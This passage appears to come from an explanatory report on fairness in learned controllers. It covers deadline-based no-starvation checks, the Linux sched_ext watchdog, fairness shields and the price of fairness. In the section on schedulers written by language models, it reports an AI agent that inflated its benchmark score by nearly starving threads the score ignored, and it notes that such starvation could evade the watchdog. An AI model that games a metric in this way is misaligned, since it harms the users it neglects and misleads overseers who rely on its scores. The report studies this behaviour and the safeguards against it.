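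Personalisation has limits even when it is technically possible. Somebody has to name the groups in advance, and the system has to identify which users belong to them. A group that makes up 1 percent of users also needs a training pool about ten times as large as a group that makes up 10 percent to reach the same precision.

Personalisation cannot help when one decision binds everyone. People may disagree about who should receive a donated kidney, but a hospital can give it to only one patient. Similarly, whether a model writes targeted political persuasion affects the people targeted, whatever the user prefers.

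For such decisions, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a floor under each person's welfare. The controller maximises total welfare subject to these floors, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below theirs. Floors set at the welfare each person would expect from a random choice can always be met, because choosing at random meets them. In the language model data, the floors prevented harms that would have taken people below them, but stricter floors lowered average welfare more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. The floors conflicted less with average welfare in the data on kidneys and food donations, where participants differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted.

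### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's accounts of how it gathers public preferences do not name a max-min or alpha-fair rule. For *Collective alignment* (2025), roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model answers, and OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreements for later research. OpenAI also offers personalisation, but says that a model's defaults remain powerful. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

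*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI research project, used the same participants' ratings of criteria for a good answer, on a scale from −10 to 10. Unlike simple choices, these ratings recorded how much people cared. If eleven people rate a criterion +4 and five rate it −10, the average is negative and the minority prevails. The full scoring method multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then adds the results for the criteria an answer meets. This is still a summed objective, with no minimum for anyone. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

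These documents cover only OpenAI, not Anthropic, Google or Meta. They also concern written guidelines and ways of scoring answers, so they don't establish how OpenAI combines conflicting choices when it trains its reward models.

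## How a no-starvation rule can be checked

Companies publish little about how their controllers weigh one person's interests against another's, so outsiders may have to judge a controller by its record. A rule against starvation is therefore most useful if violations can be detected from that record.

A no-starvation rule can be checked if it sets a deadline. Suppose the rule promises every village a nurse's visit within 30 days. A village still waiting on day 31 shows that the rule was broken, even if a nurse comes later. A promise that every village will eventually get a visit can't be refuted this way, however long the record, because a village that has waited 1,000 days could still get its visit on day 1,001.

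Computer scientists call eventual service a *liveness property*, meaning that something good happens at some point. A deadline is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens, and it is the stronger guarantee. If a village's waits for the nurse keep doubling, from one day to two, four, eight and so on, the nurse always comes back, but the waits eventually exceed any fixed deadline.

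A guarantee of a long-run share is as hard to prove broken as a guarantee of eventual service. If a site is guaranteed 10 percent of the rounds and gets none for a year, enough service later could still bring its average up to 10 percent. A designer can make the guarantee checkable by setting a minimum for every window, such as two turns in any 50 consecutive rounds.

A controller that has met every deadline so far may still miss one later. Proving that it won't requires analyzing the rule it follows, as can be done for round-robin scheduling. Most learned controllers are too complicated for such a proof, so the practical alternative is to monitor the controller while it runs and have a simpler rule ready to take over.

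### The Linux watchdog

The Linux operating system checks whether schedulers follow a no-starvation rule. Its sched_ext feature lets users replace the scheduler on a running machine with their own program. Before loading the program, Linux checks that it won't corrupt memory or loop forever, but a program can pass both of these checks and still starve some tasks.

Vernet (2022), in *sched_ext*, described failing to run waiting tasks for too long as "the most common and critical way" for such a scheduler to misbehave, and added a watchdog to catch it:

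1. Each task records the time at which it becomes ready to run.
2. The watchdog regularly scans all the tasks that are waiting.
3. If a task has waited longer than the limit, Linux removes the scheduler.
4. The default scheduler takes over, as the Linux kernel's *Extensible Scheduler Class* documentation explains.

The watchdog's limit on how long a task may wait is 30 seconds unless the scheduler's author sets a shorter one, and Linux rejects anything longer. The 30-second maximum also appears in the Linux kernel's *kernel/sched/ext_internal.h* (2025). The watchdog scans only twice per limit, so it can detect an overdue task late. In Vernet's sample output, a task had waited 6.478 seconds, apparently under a limit of 5 seconds. With a 30-second limit and a scan every 15 seconds, a task could wait almost 45 seconds before the watchdog detected it.

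Vernet also added a separate check on the system's timer that removes the scheduler if the watchdog itself doesn't run within the limit. Developers can test the watchdog with an example scheduler that has an option to stall tasks at a set interval, such as every hundredth task. Taking a waiting task off its queue and putting it back doesn't restart its waiting time. A hospital would lack that protection if it restarted a patient's waiting time after a transfer.

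The watchdog needs only one timestamp per task, and Vernet expected the overhead to be negligible. It requires no information about how the scheduler works, which group a task belongs to or how much a task gains from running.

However, one late task sends every task back to the default scheduler, and all of them lose the replacement scheduler's improvements. The method also depends on a default that doesn't starve any task. A health programme that copied it would need its own fallback, such as visiting villages in strict rotation.

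The watchdog can also fire when no task is being starved. If 2,000 tasks share one processor in turns of 20 milliseconds, each waits about 40 seconds between turns, so an equal rotation still breaks a 30-second limit. A missed deadline may therefore be caused by a lack of capacity.

### Schedulers written by language models

Researchers have recently started using language models to write schedulers for sched_ext. Typically the model writes a program, a benchmark scores it, and the model revises it to raise the score. The score acts like the reward in reinforcement learning, so any stakeholder it leaves out is at risk of starvation.

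In *Polymorph*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a scheduler and improve it on four workloads. In one workload, 11 batch threads that always had work competed with 44 threads that computed briefly and then slept. The score counted only the batch threads' output. The agent's scheduler raised that output by nearly stopping the other 44 threads.

Partly for this reason, the agent's scheduler looked excellent in the tests. On the four workloads, it improved on the Linux default by an average factor of 3.95, compared with 3.08 for the adjustable scheduler that Sysman and colleagues proposed. On two workloads it had not been tuned for, it was slightly behind, with a factor of 2.16 against 2.19.

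Sysman and colleagues don't report whether the watchdog fired. It may not have, because a thread that still runs occasionally keeps resetting the watchdog's clock. The test runs also lasted only 15 to 45 seconds, so the shortest would have ended before a 30-second limit expired.

An AI agent also wrote the adjustable scheduler, but its rule is simple enough to reason about. It serves threads in order of arrival, except that a newly woken thread can skip ahead of a limited amount of waiting work, up to 16 milliseconds in one setting. Aging gives urgent requests the same kind of head start. Sysman and colleagues conclude from the rule that no task waits forever, which no test run could establish.

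Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *MorphSched* that a language model told only to speed up one program may starve background tasks, which may eventually trigger the watchdog. Their system therefore first measures the main program and the background work under the default scheduler. It accepts a new scheduler only if the main program reaches its target and the background work keeps a set share of its original throughput, such as 85 percent.

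One test ran the Redis database as the main program and a processor stress test as the background work. The generated scheduler cut the 99th-percentile delay for database requests from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, while the background work kept 89 percent of its throughput. Across 120 combinations of machine, program and background work, the main program's results improved by an average of 26.5 percent.

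The floor applies to the background work as a whole, so it can miss a single starved thread. If one of ten background threads gets nothing, the total can still be 90 percent of what it was. The watchdog would detect this because it times each thread separately. It wouldn't detect a problem if all ten threads became very slow, but the floor would, so a designer has reason to use both. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests are not a formal proof of correctness and that production use would need stronger safeguards.

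Another approach is to look for starvation before the scheduler runs on a real machine. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) analyze the scheduler's logic for starvation and unfairness, which Linux's own checks miss, and then test it in an isolated virtual machine. A scheduler that passes gets a limited, monitored release that ends automatically if performance degrades. The paper reports that the agents made one task up to 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler, but it doesn't report how many starving schedulers the analysis caught or missed.

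### Testing for alpha-fairness

A waiting limit doesn't establish that the shares are fair. For alpha-fairness there is an exact test. Let x be the list of benefits that people actually received, and y any other list that the controller could have produced. If the possible lists include every mixture of any two of them, x is alpha-fair exactly when

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ) / xᵢ^α ≤ 0 for every feasible y

Each person's gain or loss from switching to y counts for more if that person has little under x. At α = 0, the test is whether any alternative has a higher total. At α = 1, it adds up percentage gains and losses, as in Kelly's definition of proportional fairness.

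Take the two sites that yield 10 units and 1 unit an hour, and suppose a controller gives the first site 90 percent of the time. The benefits are 9 and 0.1. An alternative with an 80–20 split yields 8 and 0.2, so at α = 1 the sum is

(8 − 9)/9 + (0.2 − 0.1)/0.1 ≈ 0.89

This sum is positive, so the 90–10 split fails. An even split yields 5 and 0.5, and it passes because every other division of the full hour gives a sum of exactly zero. For any α above 0, an allocation that starves a site fails the test if some alternative would give that site anything, because dividing by a benefit of almost zero makes the site's gain very large.

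One better alternative is enough to show that an allocation is unfair, just as one late visit is enough to show that a deadline was missed. But the checker must also know that the alternative was possible, and the record of benefits doesn't show that. Suppose two sites received benefits of 5 and 0.5 units, and the second site's came from half an hour of visits. The allocation passes if that site could never have had more than 1 unit an hour. It fails if better-planned visits would have yielded 2 units an hour, because the same half-hour would then have produced 1 unit.

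Showing that an allocation passes is harder still, because the test covers every alternative. Fixing x also fixes the weights 1/xᵢ^α, so the checker has to find the y with the highest weighted sum. With two sites and one hour, checking the two extreme splits is enough. For a controller whose actions change what happens later, finding the best y means solving a new reinforcement learning problem. If the search finds nothing better, the allocation may be fair or the search may have failed, as it did for the crop-harvesting agent that missed the highest total.

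The best available choice can also fail the test when mixtures are impossible. Suppose the only options are (2, 2) and (6, 0.5). The first is better under proportional fairness because its product is 4 instead of 3. But switching to the second would raise one benefit by 200 percent and lower the other by 75 percent, so the first option fails the test.

### Monitors and shields

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed checks that run alongside a learned system. A *fairness monitor* tracks how a system treats different groups and raises an alarm. A *fairness shield* can also overrule a decision. Like the Linux watchdog, a shield can work without access to the model's internals.

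*Fairness Shields* (2024) introduced shields that check each decision and change as few as possible. They guarantee fairness after a fixed number of decisions or at the end of each period. Suppose a nurse makes 20 visits a month and the hill villages must get at least 4. A simple shield lets the controller choose freely until the visits left equal the visits still owed to the hill villages, and then sends the nurse there for the rest of the month.

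This guarantee is a safety property, since a month with only three hill visits breaks it. But it leaves the same kind of gap as the block rule for tuberculosis calls, because 32 visits in a row could go elsewhere.

Shields often limit the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, which takes more calculation. The shield has to count the people it accepts and rejects in each group. To intervene as little as possible, it can work backwards from the last decision and find the best choice for every combination of those four counts. There are about 4.6 million combinations for 100 decisions and about 42 billion for 1,000. The calculation also needs estimates of who will arrive and what the controller will propose. If those estimates are wrong, the shield may overrule the controller more often than necessary.

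*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes four types of shield, which differ in how long they apply and when they are calculated. The first covers a single fixed horizon. Two others reuse that shield in every period without recalculating it. The fourth, called dynamic, is recalculated at the start of each period while the system is running. The researchers tested the shields on benchmark datasets, with controllers that had already been trained for fairness.

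Other shields give weaker guarantees. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias can change. Its shield can alter the bias or the outcome to keep a fairness measure within a target range. The designer sets how far ahead to predict and the acceptable probability of error. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) uses random interventions and proves "almost sure convergence", a long-run guarantee that holds with probability 1. No finite record can refute such a guarantee, so an auditor would need a separate limit for each month or year.

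A controller can also starve people while accepting both groups at equal rates. If it accepts 2 percent of applicants from each group, it satisfies a shield of this kind, even if the same people apply every month and are never accepted. Detecting this requires tracking how long each person has waited.

### Service that helps nobody

A controller can meet a deadline by giving service that is too small to matter. In the watchdog code in the Linux kernel's *kernel/sched/ext/ext.c* (2022), a task's waiting time resets as soon as the scheduler picks it to run. A task that runs for one millisecond every 29 seconds therefore never exceeds the watchdog's limit, although it gets only about 0.003 percent of the processor's time.

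A check can also miss starvation if it times only the wait for each turn. A request may need many short turns, so it can take very long even if each turn comes well within the limit. Sysman and colleagues ran a database alongside batch work under two replacement schedulers that used 20-millisecond turns. One request in a hundred took longer than about 4 seconds under one scheduler and 10 seconds under the other, compared with 18 milliseconds under the Linux default. They explain that under the slightly better of the two replacements, database processes kept waiting behind batch work and the database fell behind.

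A better rule sets a minimum amount of useful service in each period, such as one completed examination every 30 days. But "useful" has to be measured, and a controller that learns from the measure may find a way to satisfy it without providing useful service. The person who needs the service may be the best judge of whether it arrived, so a health programme could count patients as waiting until they confirm that they have been examined.

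### Groups too small to test

Checking a rule about rates requires enough decisions to distinguish unfair treatment from bad luck. Suppose a fair system would accept 10 percent of a group's applications, and all 20 of the group's applications so far have been rejected. That would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The probability falls below 5 percent only after 29 rejections in a row.

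Estimating a rate takes more data. Under a standard statistical bound, it takes 185 decisions to be 95 percent confident that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate. With 20 decisions, the margin is 30 points. A group with one applicant has an acceptance rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so neither decision can bring it close to 50 percent.

Random schedules are hard to check for the same reason. Herlihy and colleagues guaranteed some tuberculosis patients a 5.6 percent chance of a call each day. A patient would have to go more than 50 days without a call before the gap was evidence, at the 5 percent level, that the guarantee had been broken. In a programme with 100 such patients, about six would get no calls in their first 50 days even if the guarantee were kept.

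A deadline can be checked for each person individually. If one person waits 31 days, a 30-day rule has been broken, even if nobody else belongs to that person's group.

### People who never enter the queue

The Linux watchdog scans only a list of tasks that are ready to run, so it can't detect a task that never joins the list. This is sensible for a computer because a sleeping task usually has nothing to do. But a sick person with no referral may badly need care, and a check of waiting times would miss them because they aren't on the waiting list.

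In the Indian maternal-health programme, a rule that every woman on the list must get a call within a month would not cover the women the researchers had excluded for barely listening to the messages.

People who leave the queue before being served create a similar gap in the record. If a patient gives up after 29 days, the wait never reaches a 30-day limit, and the record looks better than if the patient had stayed. An auditor should count these departures separately and compare the queue with an independent list of people in need, such as a census or a register of births, though that list may also omit people who are missing from the queue.

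### When the controller cannot avoid starvation

Some controllers cannot guarantee fair shares, whatever their designers intended. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, a 2022 paper by Venkat Arun, Mohammad Alizadeh and Hari Balakrishnan, proves this for a broad class of Internet congestion controllers designed to use the whole link while keeping delay within a narrow range. In the theorem, starvation means that one connection's rate can be an arbitrarily small fraction of another's, so the slower connection may still get something.

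Delay has causes other than congestion. Suppose each sender sets its rate to 48 kilobits divided by the queuing delay it detects. Two connections share a link where the real queuing delay is 1 millisecond, so each should send 48 megabits a second. But a wireless device delays one connection's acknowledgements by another 9 milliseconds. If that sender counts the extra delay as queuing delay, it sends only 4.8 megabits a second.

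The ratio between the two senders' rates grows as links get faster. If the real queuing delay is 0.1 milliseconds, the unaffected sender transmits 480 megabits a second and the other about 5.3, because the extra 9 milliseconds is 90 times the real delay.

Under the theorem, starvation can occur when delay from causes other than congestion varies by more than twice the range within which the controller normally holds its delay. Arun and colleagues demonstrated starvation on an emulated link with three existing controllers, including PCC Vivace, which learns its sending rate as it runs. They suggest letting the controller's delay vary by at least half as much as the expected variation from other causes. The controller can then distinguish congestion from those other causes, but users get a less steady delay.

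To find out whether a controller gives a delayed connection too little of a shared link, a tester would have to delay one connection deliberately and compare both connections' rates at that link. A waiting limit could miss the imbalance entirely, because the slower connection's data keeps getting through. A good score in simulation on Jain's index, the measure used for Fair-Aurora, wouldn't rule out the problem on a network with different delays. Adding a fairness term to the reward wouldn't fix the imbalance, because the slowed sender's measurements look the same as they would on a crowded link.

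## What fairness costs in total output

Even when a controller can guarantee fair shares, doing so usually lowers the total. The *price of fairness* is the share of the maximum total that a fair rule gives up:

price = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total

For the two sites that yield 10 units and 1 unit an hour, the highest total is 10. Proportional fairness produces 5.5, a loss of 45 percent, and under max-min fairness the loss is 82 percent.

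In 2011 the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved upper limits on this price that depend only on n, the number of parties sharing the resource. For proportional fairness, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

and for max-min fairness it is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Number of parties | Limit under proportional fairness | Limit under max-min fairness |
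|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The theorem requires the set of possible allocations to be closed and bounded, and to contain every mixture of any two of its members. It also requires every party to have the same maximum, meaning the most benefit a party could get if the controller ignored everyone else. The two sites have maximums of 10 and 1, so fairness can reduce their total output by far more than the theorem's limits for two parties.

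These are worst cases, and fairness sometimes doesn't reduce total output at all. If ten phones with equally strong signals share one mast, every division of the airtime delivers the same total amount of data.

### Why the limits hold

Suppose the most that anyone can get is 1, and let M be the highest possible total.

The proof for max-min fairness mixes allocations. The controller spends a fraction w of its time on the allocation with the highest total, M. If that allocation gives someone only 0.3, the controller spends a further 0.7 × w of its time on that person's best allocation. Everyone then averages at least w. Across all n people, the shortfalls from 1 add up to n − M, so the whole schedule takes w × (1 + n − M) of the time. This can't exceed 1, so w can be as high as 1/(n − M + 1).

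Max-min fairness must give everyone at least this much, for a total of at least n/(n − M + 1). Dividing by M gives the share of the maximum total that survives:

n / (M × (n − M + 1))

This is lowest when M is (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

The proof for proportional fairness uses the test for alpha-fairness at α = 1. If x is the fair allocation and y is any other possible one, the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ add up to at most n, the number of people. For each person i, some possible y gives that person the maximum of 1, so 1/xᵢ is at most n and xᵢ is at least 1/n.

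Now suppose the highest total comes from giving m people 1 each and everyone else nothing. By the same test, 1/xᵢ averages at most n/m among those m people, so together they have at least m²/n under the fair allocation. The others have at least (n − m)/n between them. Dividing the sum of these two amounts by the highest total, m, gives

m/n + 1/m − 1/n

which is lowest at m = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n. The argument also works when the highest total gives some people only part of their maximum.

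The true limit for proportional fairness is slightly lower when √n is not a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) derives the exact values, which lower the limit for two parties from 8.6 to 6.7 percent.

### How close real cases come

Fairness can reduce a network's total output by the full limit for 100 parties. Suppose ten links in a row each carry 10 megabits a second. Each link has one short connection, and 90 long connections cross all ten links. Giving all the capacity to the short connections maximizes the total, at 100 megabits a second. Proportional fairness gives each short connection 1 megabit a second and each long one 0.1, for a total of 19, which is 81 percent below the maximum.

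Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) use networks of this shape in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* and argue that they are realistic. Long routes across several busy links are common, but this example also requires nine in ten connections to cross every link and the rest to cross only one.

The same paper uses air-traffic data to measure how much fairness reduces total output. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration must reallocate take-off and landing slots, and its existing rule follows the original schedule. The researchers modelled four airlines with about 4,000 daily flights between 54 airports. An airline's benefit was the number of minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing rule, with a minute of delay in the air counting as 1.5 minutes on the ground. The table shows the minutes saved on 13 May 2005.

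| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 |
| Proportional fairness | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 |
| Max-min fairness | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 |

Maximizing total savings left Airline 1 with no improvement, and on a second day, in July 2006, it left two of the four airlines with none. Proportional fairness reduced total savings by 5 to 7 percent on these days and max-min fairness reduced them by 6 to 9 percent, far below the respective limits of 25 and 36 percent for four parties.

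Fairness reduced total output much more when the researchers counted each passenger's delay instead of each flight's. The loss rose to 21–23 percent under proportional fairness and 27–31 percent under max-min fairness. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so saving a minute on one of their flights reduced total passenger delay by more. On the May day, max-min fairness added about 1.9 minutes of delay for passengers of Airlines 3 and 4 for every minute it saved passengers of Airlines 1 and 2.

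Two simulated days cannot establish what is typical, but they show that fairness can reduce total output by much less than the limit. They also show that the reduction for the same day's flights can be small or large, depending on what the designer counts.

### Unequal maximums and indivisible jobs

Fairness can reduce total output more when some parties could gain much more than others. Bertsimas and colleagues extend their limits on this loss to such cases using the ratio between the parties' largest and smallest maximum gains. With two parties and a ratio of 10, the limit is 45 percent for proportional fairness and 82 percent for max-min fairness, so treating the two sites fairly loses about as much output as it can for any such pair.

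According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, the worst possible price over all combinations of maximums is 1 − 1/n for n parties under both rules, which is 50 percent for two parties and 99 percent for 100. The price approaches this level when one party has a very large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

However, the manuscript's version of max-min fairness equalises each party's *share of its own maximum*. The two sites then get 5 units and 0.5, the same as under proportional fairness. If the rule equalises the benefits themselves, the loss in total output for two parties can approach 100 percent. With yields of 10 and 0.01, for example, each site gets about 0.01 units, and total output is 99.8 percent below its maximum.

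A designer could restore equal maximums by recording each benefit as a share of the party's own maximum. Half an hour at either site would then count as 0.5, every division of the hour would total 1, and the measured loss in total output from an even split would fall from 45 percent to zero. This drop would come entirely from the change in measurement, because the sites would still receive 5 units and 0.5 units.

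The limits can also fail when the controller cannot mix allocations. Suppose a machine has 100 free hours. One user has a 100-hour job and a one-hour job, and another user has only a one-hour job. If benefit is measured in hours of completed work, total benefit is greatest when the machine runs the long job. Under max-min fairness, the machine runs the two short jobs instead and is idle for 98 hours.

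*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy, 2015) shows that the price of max-min fairness can approach 100 percent in such problems. It also proves that the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − 1/n, even without mixtures or equal maximums. This limit follows from the test above, because if the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ add up to at most n, the total of y is at most n times the total of x. But without mixtures, even the best available choice can fail the test, and in the machine example no schedule passes it.

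### Choosing alpha by its cost

The worst-case loss in total output rises with α. When all stakeholders have the same maximum utility, the share of the maximum total that is guaranteed to remain shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), where n is the number of stakeholders. This rate is 1/√n for proportional fairness (α = 1) and approaches 1/n as α grows.

Bertsimas and colleagues also calculate a *price of efficiency*, which is how much less the worst-off party gets than it would under max-min fairness, as a percentage. Their formulas give these limits for four parties:

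| α | Largest possible loss of total | Largest possible loss to the worst-off party |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| Infinity (max-min fairness) | 36% | 0% |

The two losses are nearly equal at α = 2, which Bertsimas and colleagues suggest to a manager who wants to balance them. A manager who will accept a loss of at most 20 percent of the total should choose an α of about 0.6. (The paper suggests about 1 in one passage and about 0.5 in another.)

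Proportional fairness can leave one party with very little when there are many parties. With 100 parties, the worst-off may get only 2 percent of what it would get under max-min fairness. For example, 99 parties might get their maximum and one a hundredth of its maximum, when max-min fairness would have given each about half.

A designer could instead choose α by calculating the losses on past data. Bertsimas and colleagues argue against this for air traffic, because each airline would want to use the days that favour it. A worst-case limit avoids that dispute, but it may be too cautious. On the flight-delay figures, a manager who accepted a 20 percent loss could have chosen full max-min fairness, since the actual loss was less than 9 percent.

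### When a fairer rule produces more

The worst-case limit always rises with α, but the actual price sometimes falls. Suppose three people share a service, and the controller can follow either of two plans or any mixture of them:

| Plan | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 1.2 | 2 | 12.8 | 16 |

Switching from A to B raises the first person's benefit by 20 percent and the third's by 28 percent, but halves the second's. The 50 percent loss exceeds the two gains combined, so A is the choice under proportional fairness. B is the choice under max-min fairness because its worst-off person gets more than A's. B also has the higher total.

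Fairer allocations can sometimes deliver more data in total. In *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* (2006), Tang, Wang and Low constructed the first example, a network where throughput increases as the fairness parameter α rises. Max-min fairness can therefore deliver more in total than proportional fairness. Every earlier published example from networking had suggested that fairer allocations deliver less, and Tang, Wang and Low worked out exactly when this is true. No allocation can deliver more than the highest possible total, so the price of fairness is never negative. Nicosia and colleagues prove that a fairer allocation can deliver more than a less fair one only when there are at least three parties.

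Under a fair rule, adding capacity can also lower total throughput. Suppose one long connection crosses four links, each of which also has a short connection. Three links can carry 10 megabits per second and the fourth can carry 2. Max-min fairness gives the long connection 1, the short connection on the narrow link 1, and the other short connections 9 each, for a total of 29. Doubling the narrow link's capacity to 4 gives both of its connections 2 each, but leaves only 8 for each of the other short connections. The total falls to 28, although the two slowest connections are now twice as fast.

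Wang's *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (2005) reports that total throughput can fall when every link gains the same amount of capacity, but always rises when every link's capacity grows by the same percentage.

### Costs over time and costs of running the rule

All of these calculations treat the set of possible allocations as fixed, but an allocation can change which ones are possible later if neglected people leave or deteriorate. In the recommender example with three content providers, keeping the third provider lowers the first round's total by 4 percent but raises the ten-round total from 84 units to 98, so a calculation based on the first round alone would wrongly show a net loss.

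Counting later effects can also increase the measured loss of output from fairness. The nurse who visits only patient A gives up 1 unit by switching to B for one visit at the start, but 6.9 units by switching after ten rounds, because B's condition has deteriorated. A programme that postpones fairness may therefore give up more output to achieve it.

Training and monitoring require extra trial runs, computing time and staff. Enforcing fair shares in a network also takes memory and messages. Dutta, Das and colleagues (2005), in *Low State Fairness*, study how much of each is necessary for approximate max-min fairness. The price of fairness doesn't include any of these resources, and a rule with a lower price doesn't necessarily need fewer of them. For example, strict rotation is trivial to run but can give up a lot of output, and a rule that gives up little may be hard to train.

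Imperfect training can also distort the measured loss in output from fairness. The crop-harvesting agent that collected 700 units had missed the highest total, so treating its result as the maximum would give a loss of −15 percent for the adjusted version, which collected 804. A poorly trained fair controller would cause the opposite error, making the loss look larger than it is.

### Levelling down

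Giving up some of the total output to help the worst-off is different from giving it up to make people equal. Suppose proportional fairness gives the two sites 5 and 0.5 units, and a controller then wastes 4.5 of the first site's units. Jain's index rises from 0.60 to its maximum of 1, although neither site has gained. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture. If equality is good in itself, then harming the better-off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it helps no one.

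Some egalitarians, such as the philosopher Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down can be better in one respect, but they argue that it can still be much worse overall because equality is only one value among several. A person can reasonably hold this view, but a controller trained only to maximise an equality index has no other value in its objective to count against levelling down.

Jain's index can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone, and other equality measures have similar faults. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the Gini index, the standard deviation and the gap between the highest and lowest benefits all rank benefits of (0.45, 0.55, 0.72) as fairer than (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), although the first set has a lower total and a lower minimum. They therefore measure fairness by the lowest benefit.

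Maximising the lowest benefit may allow levelling down, though it doesn't reward it. Benefits of (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.5) have the same minimum, so a controller that maximises only the minimum could choose either. Nicosia and colleagues exclude any allocation that could be improved for somebody without making anyone else worse off. Strict max-min fairness also rules out (0.5, 0.5), because the first site could gain without the second losing anything.

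Defenders of max-min fairness can therefore reply that it never lowers the worst-off person's benefit for the sake of equality, or discards a benefit that someone could have without making anyone else worse off. This answers the levelling-down objection, but not the complaint that max-min fairness can give up nearly everyone's benefit for a tiny gain to the worst-off, as in the case of the village that service barely helped.

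Parfit instead proposed giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, without valuing equality for its own sake. Alpha-fairness with a finite α does this because each person's weight depends only on what that person already has, so levelling down always lowers the score.

### The sum as the yardstick

The price of fairness measures every rule by the total, so maximizing the total has a price of zero by definition and no other rule can do better. Bertsimas and colleagues say they use the total because managers already do so in practice and because it is the only acceptable measure of efficiency when the parties can compensate each other with money.

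Compensation is a strong argument for maximising the sum when the payments actually happen. Suppose that one unit of benefit is worth one pound at either site, and that the first site can pay the second. Maximising the sum gives the first site 10 units, and a payment of 5 pounds leaves each site with the equivalent of 5. Proportional fairness would leave them with 5 and 0.5, so maximising the sum and sharing the proceeds is better for the second site and no worse for the first.

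The argument is much weaker when compensation is impossible, which Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge is often the case in the problems they study. A patient who receives a liver can't pass some of the extra years to one who doesn't. An allocation may still produce the most total years of life, but calling it efficient for that reason assumes that a year counts the same whoever gets it. Supporters of alpha-fairness reject this assumption, so a large loss in total output can't by itself show that they are wrong.

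The loss in total output still matters. Passengers of Airlines 3 and 4 would wait longer under max-min fairness, and even people who give more weight to the worst-off have reason to care about those delays. A designer can report the worst-off party's loss alongside the loss in total output. On both air-traffic days, maximising the sum deprived the worst-off airline of all the savings it would have had under max-min fairness.

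## Whose welfare, in what units, over what period

Any figure for total benefit depends on what the designer measured and for whom. In 2019, researchers examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health care costs and treated them as a measure of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No value of α would have corrected this disparity, because every welfare function would have used the same misleading cost figures.

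### What can be compared between people

Even an accurate measure of each person's benefit may not allow comparisons between people. Hall and colleagues explain how the available comparisons narrow the choice of welfare function, assuming that nobody has priority over anyone else.

| What the designer can compare between people | A statement that makes sense | Welfare function |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | This change costs A twice as much as B | Sum |
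| Rankings only | A is worse off than B | Max-min |
| Nothing | This change costs A twice as much as that one | Product of gains over a benchmark |
| Gains, losses and levels | A is worse off than B by 3 units | Average, adjusted for inequality |

Rewriting the numbers should not change the decision if it preserves all the meaningful information. Suppose the designer knows only who is better off than whom, and has recorded two outcomes as (1, 9) and (4, 5). The first has the higher sum, 10 to 9. Taking the square root of every number preserves all the rankings, but the sums become 4 and 4.24, so the second outcome now has the higher sum. The lowest benefit is higher in the second outcome both before and after the change.

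Rankings alone would also allow a designer to maximise the median person's benefit, or even the best-off person's. Max-min follows only if the designer also assumes that moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing their order, never makes the outcome worse. That assumption is a moral judgement and doesn't come from the measurements.

If welfare can't be compared between people in any way, the impossibility result mentioned earlier rules out every formula that takes more than one person into account. Hall and colleagues avoid this by adding a benchmark, an outcome worse for everyone than any other under consideration. The designer then multiplies each person's gain over the benchmark by everyone else's. This is proportional fairness measured from the benchmark, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the unit used to measure each person's welfare.

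Hall and colleagues apply these rules to the solar producers whose power line can't carry all their output. Suppose again that three producers could supply 10, 10 and 3 kilowatts, but the line can carry only 8. A lost kilowatt may cost some producers more than others because their contracts and generating costs differ. The table shows how many kilowatts the small producer sells at different levels of cost per lost kilowatt, relative to the other two producers.

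| Rule | A third as much | The same | Three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost (sum) | 0 | 0 to 3, all tied | 3 |
| Lowest cost to the hardest-hit producer (max-min) | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Highest product of sales | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

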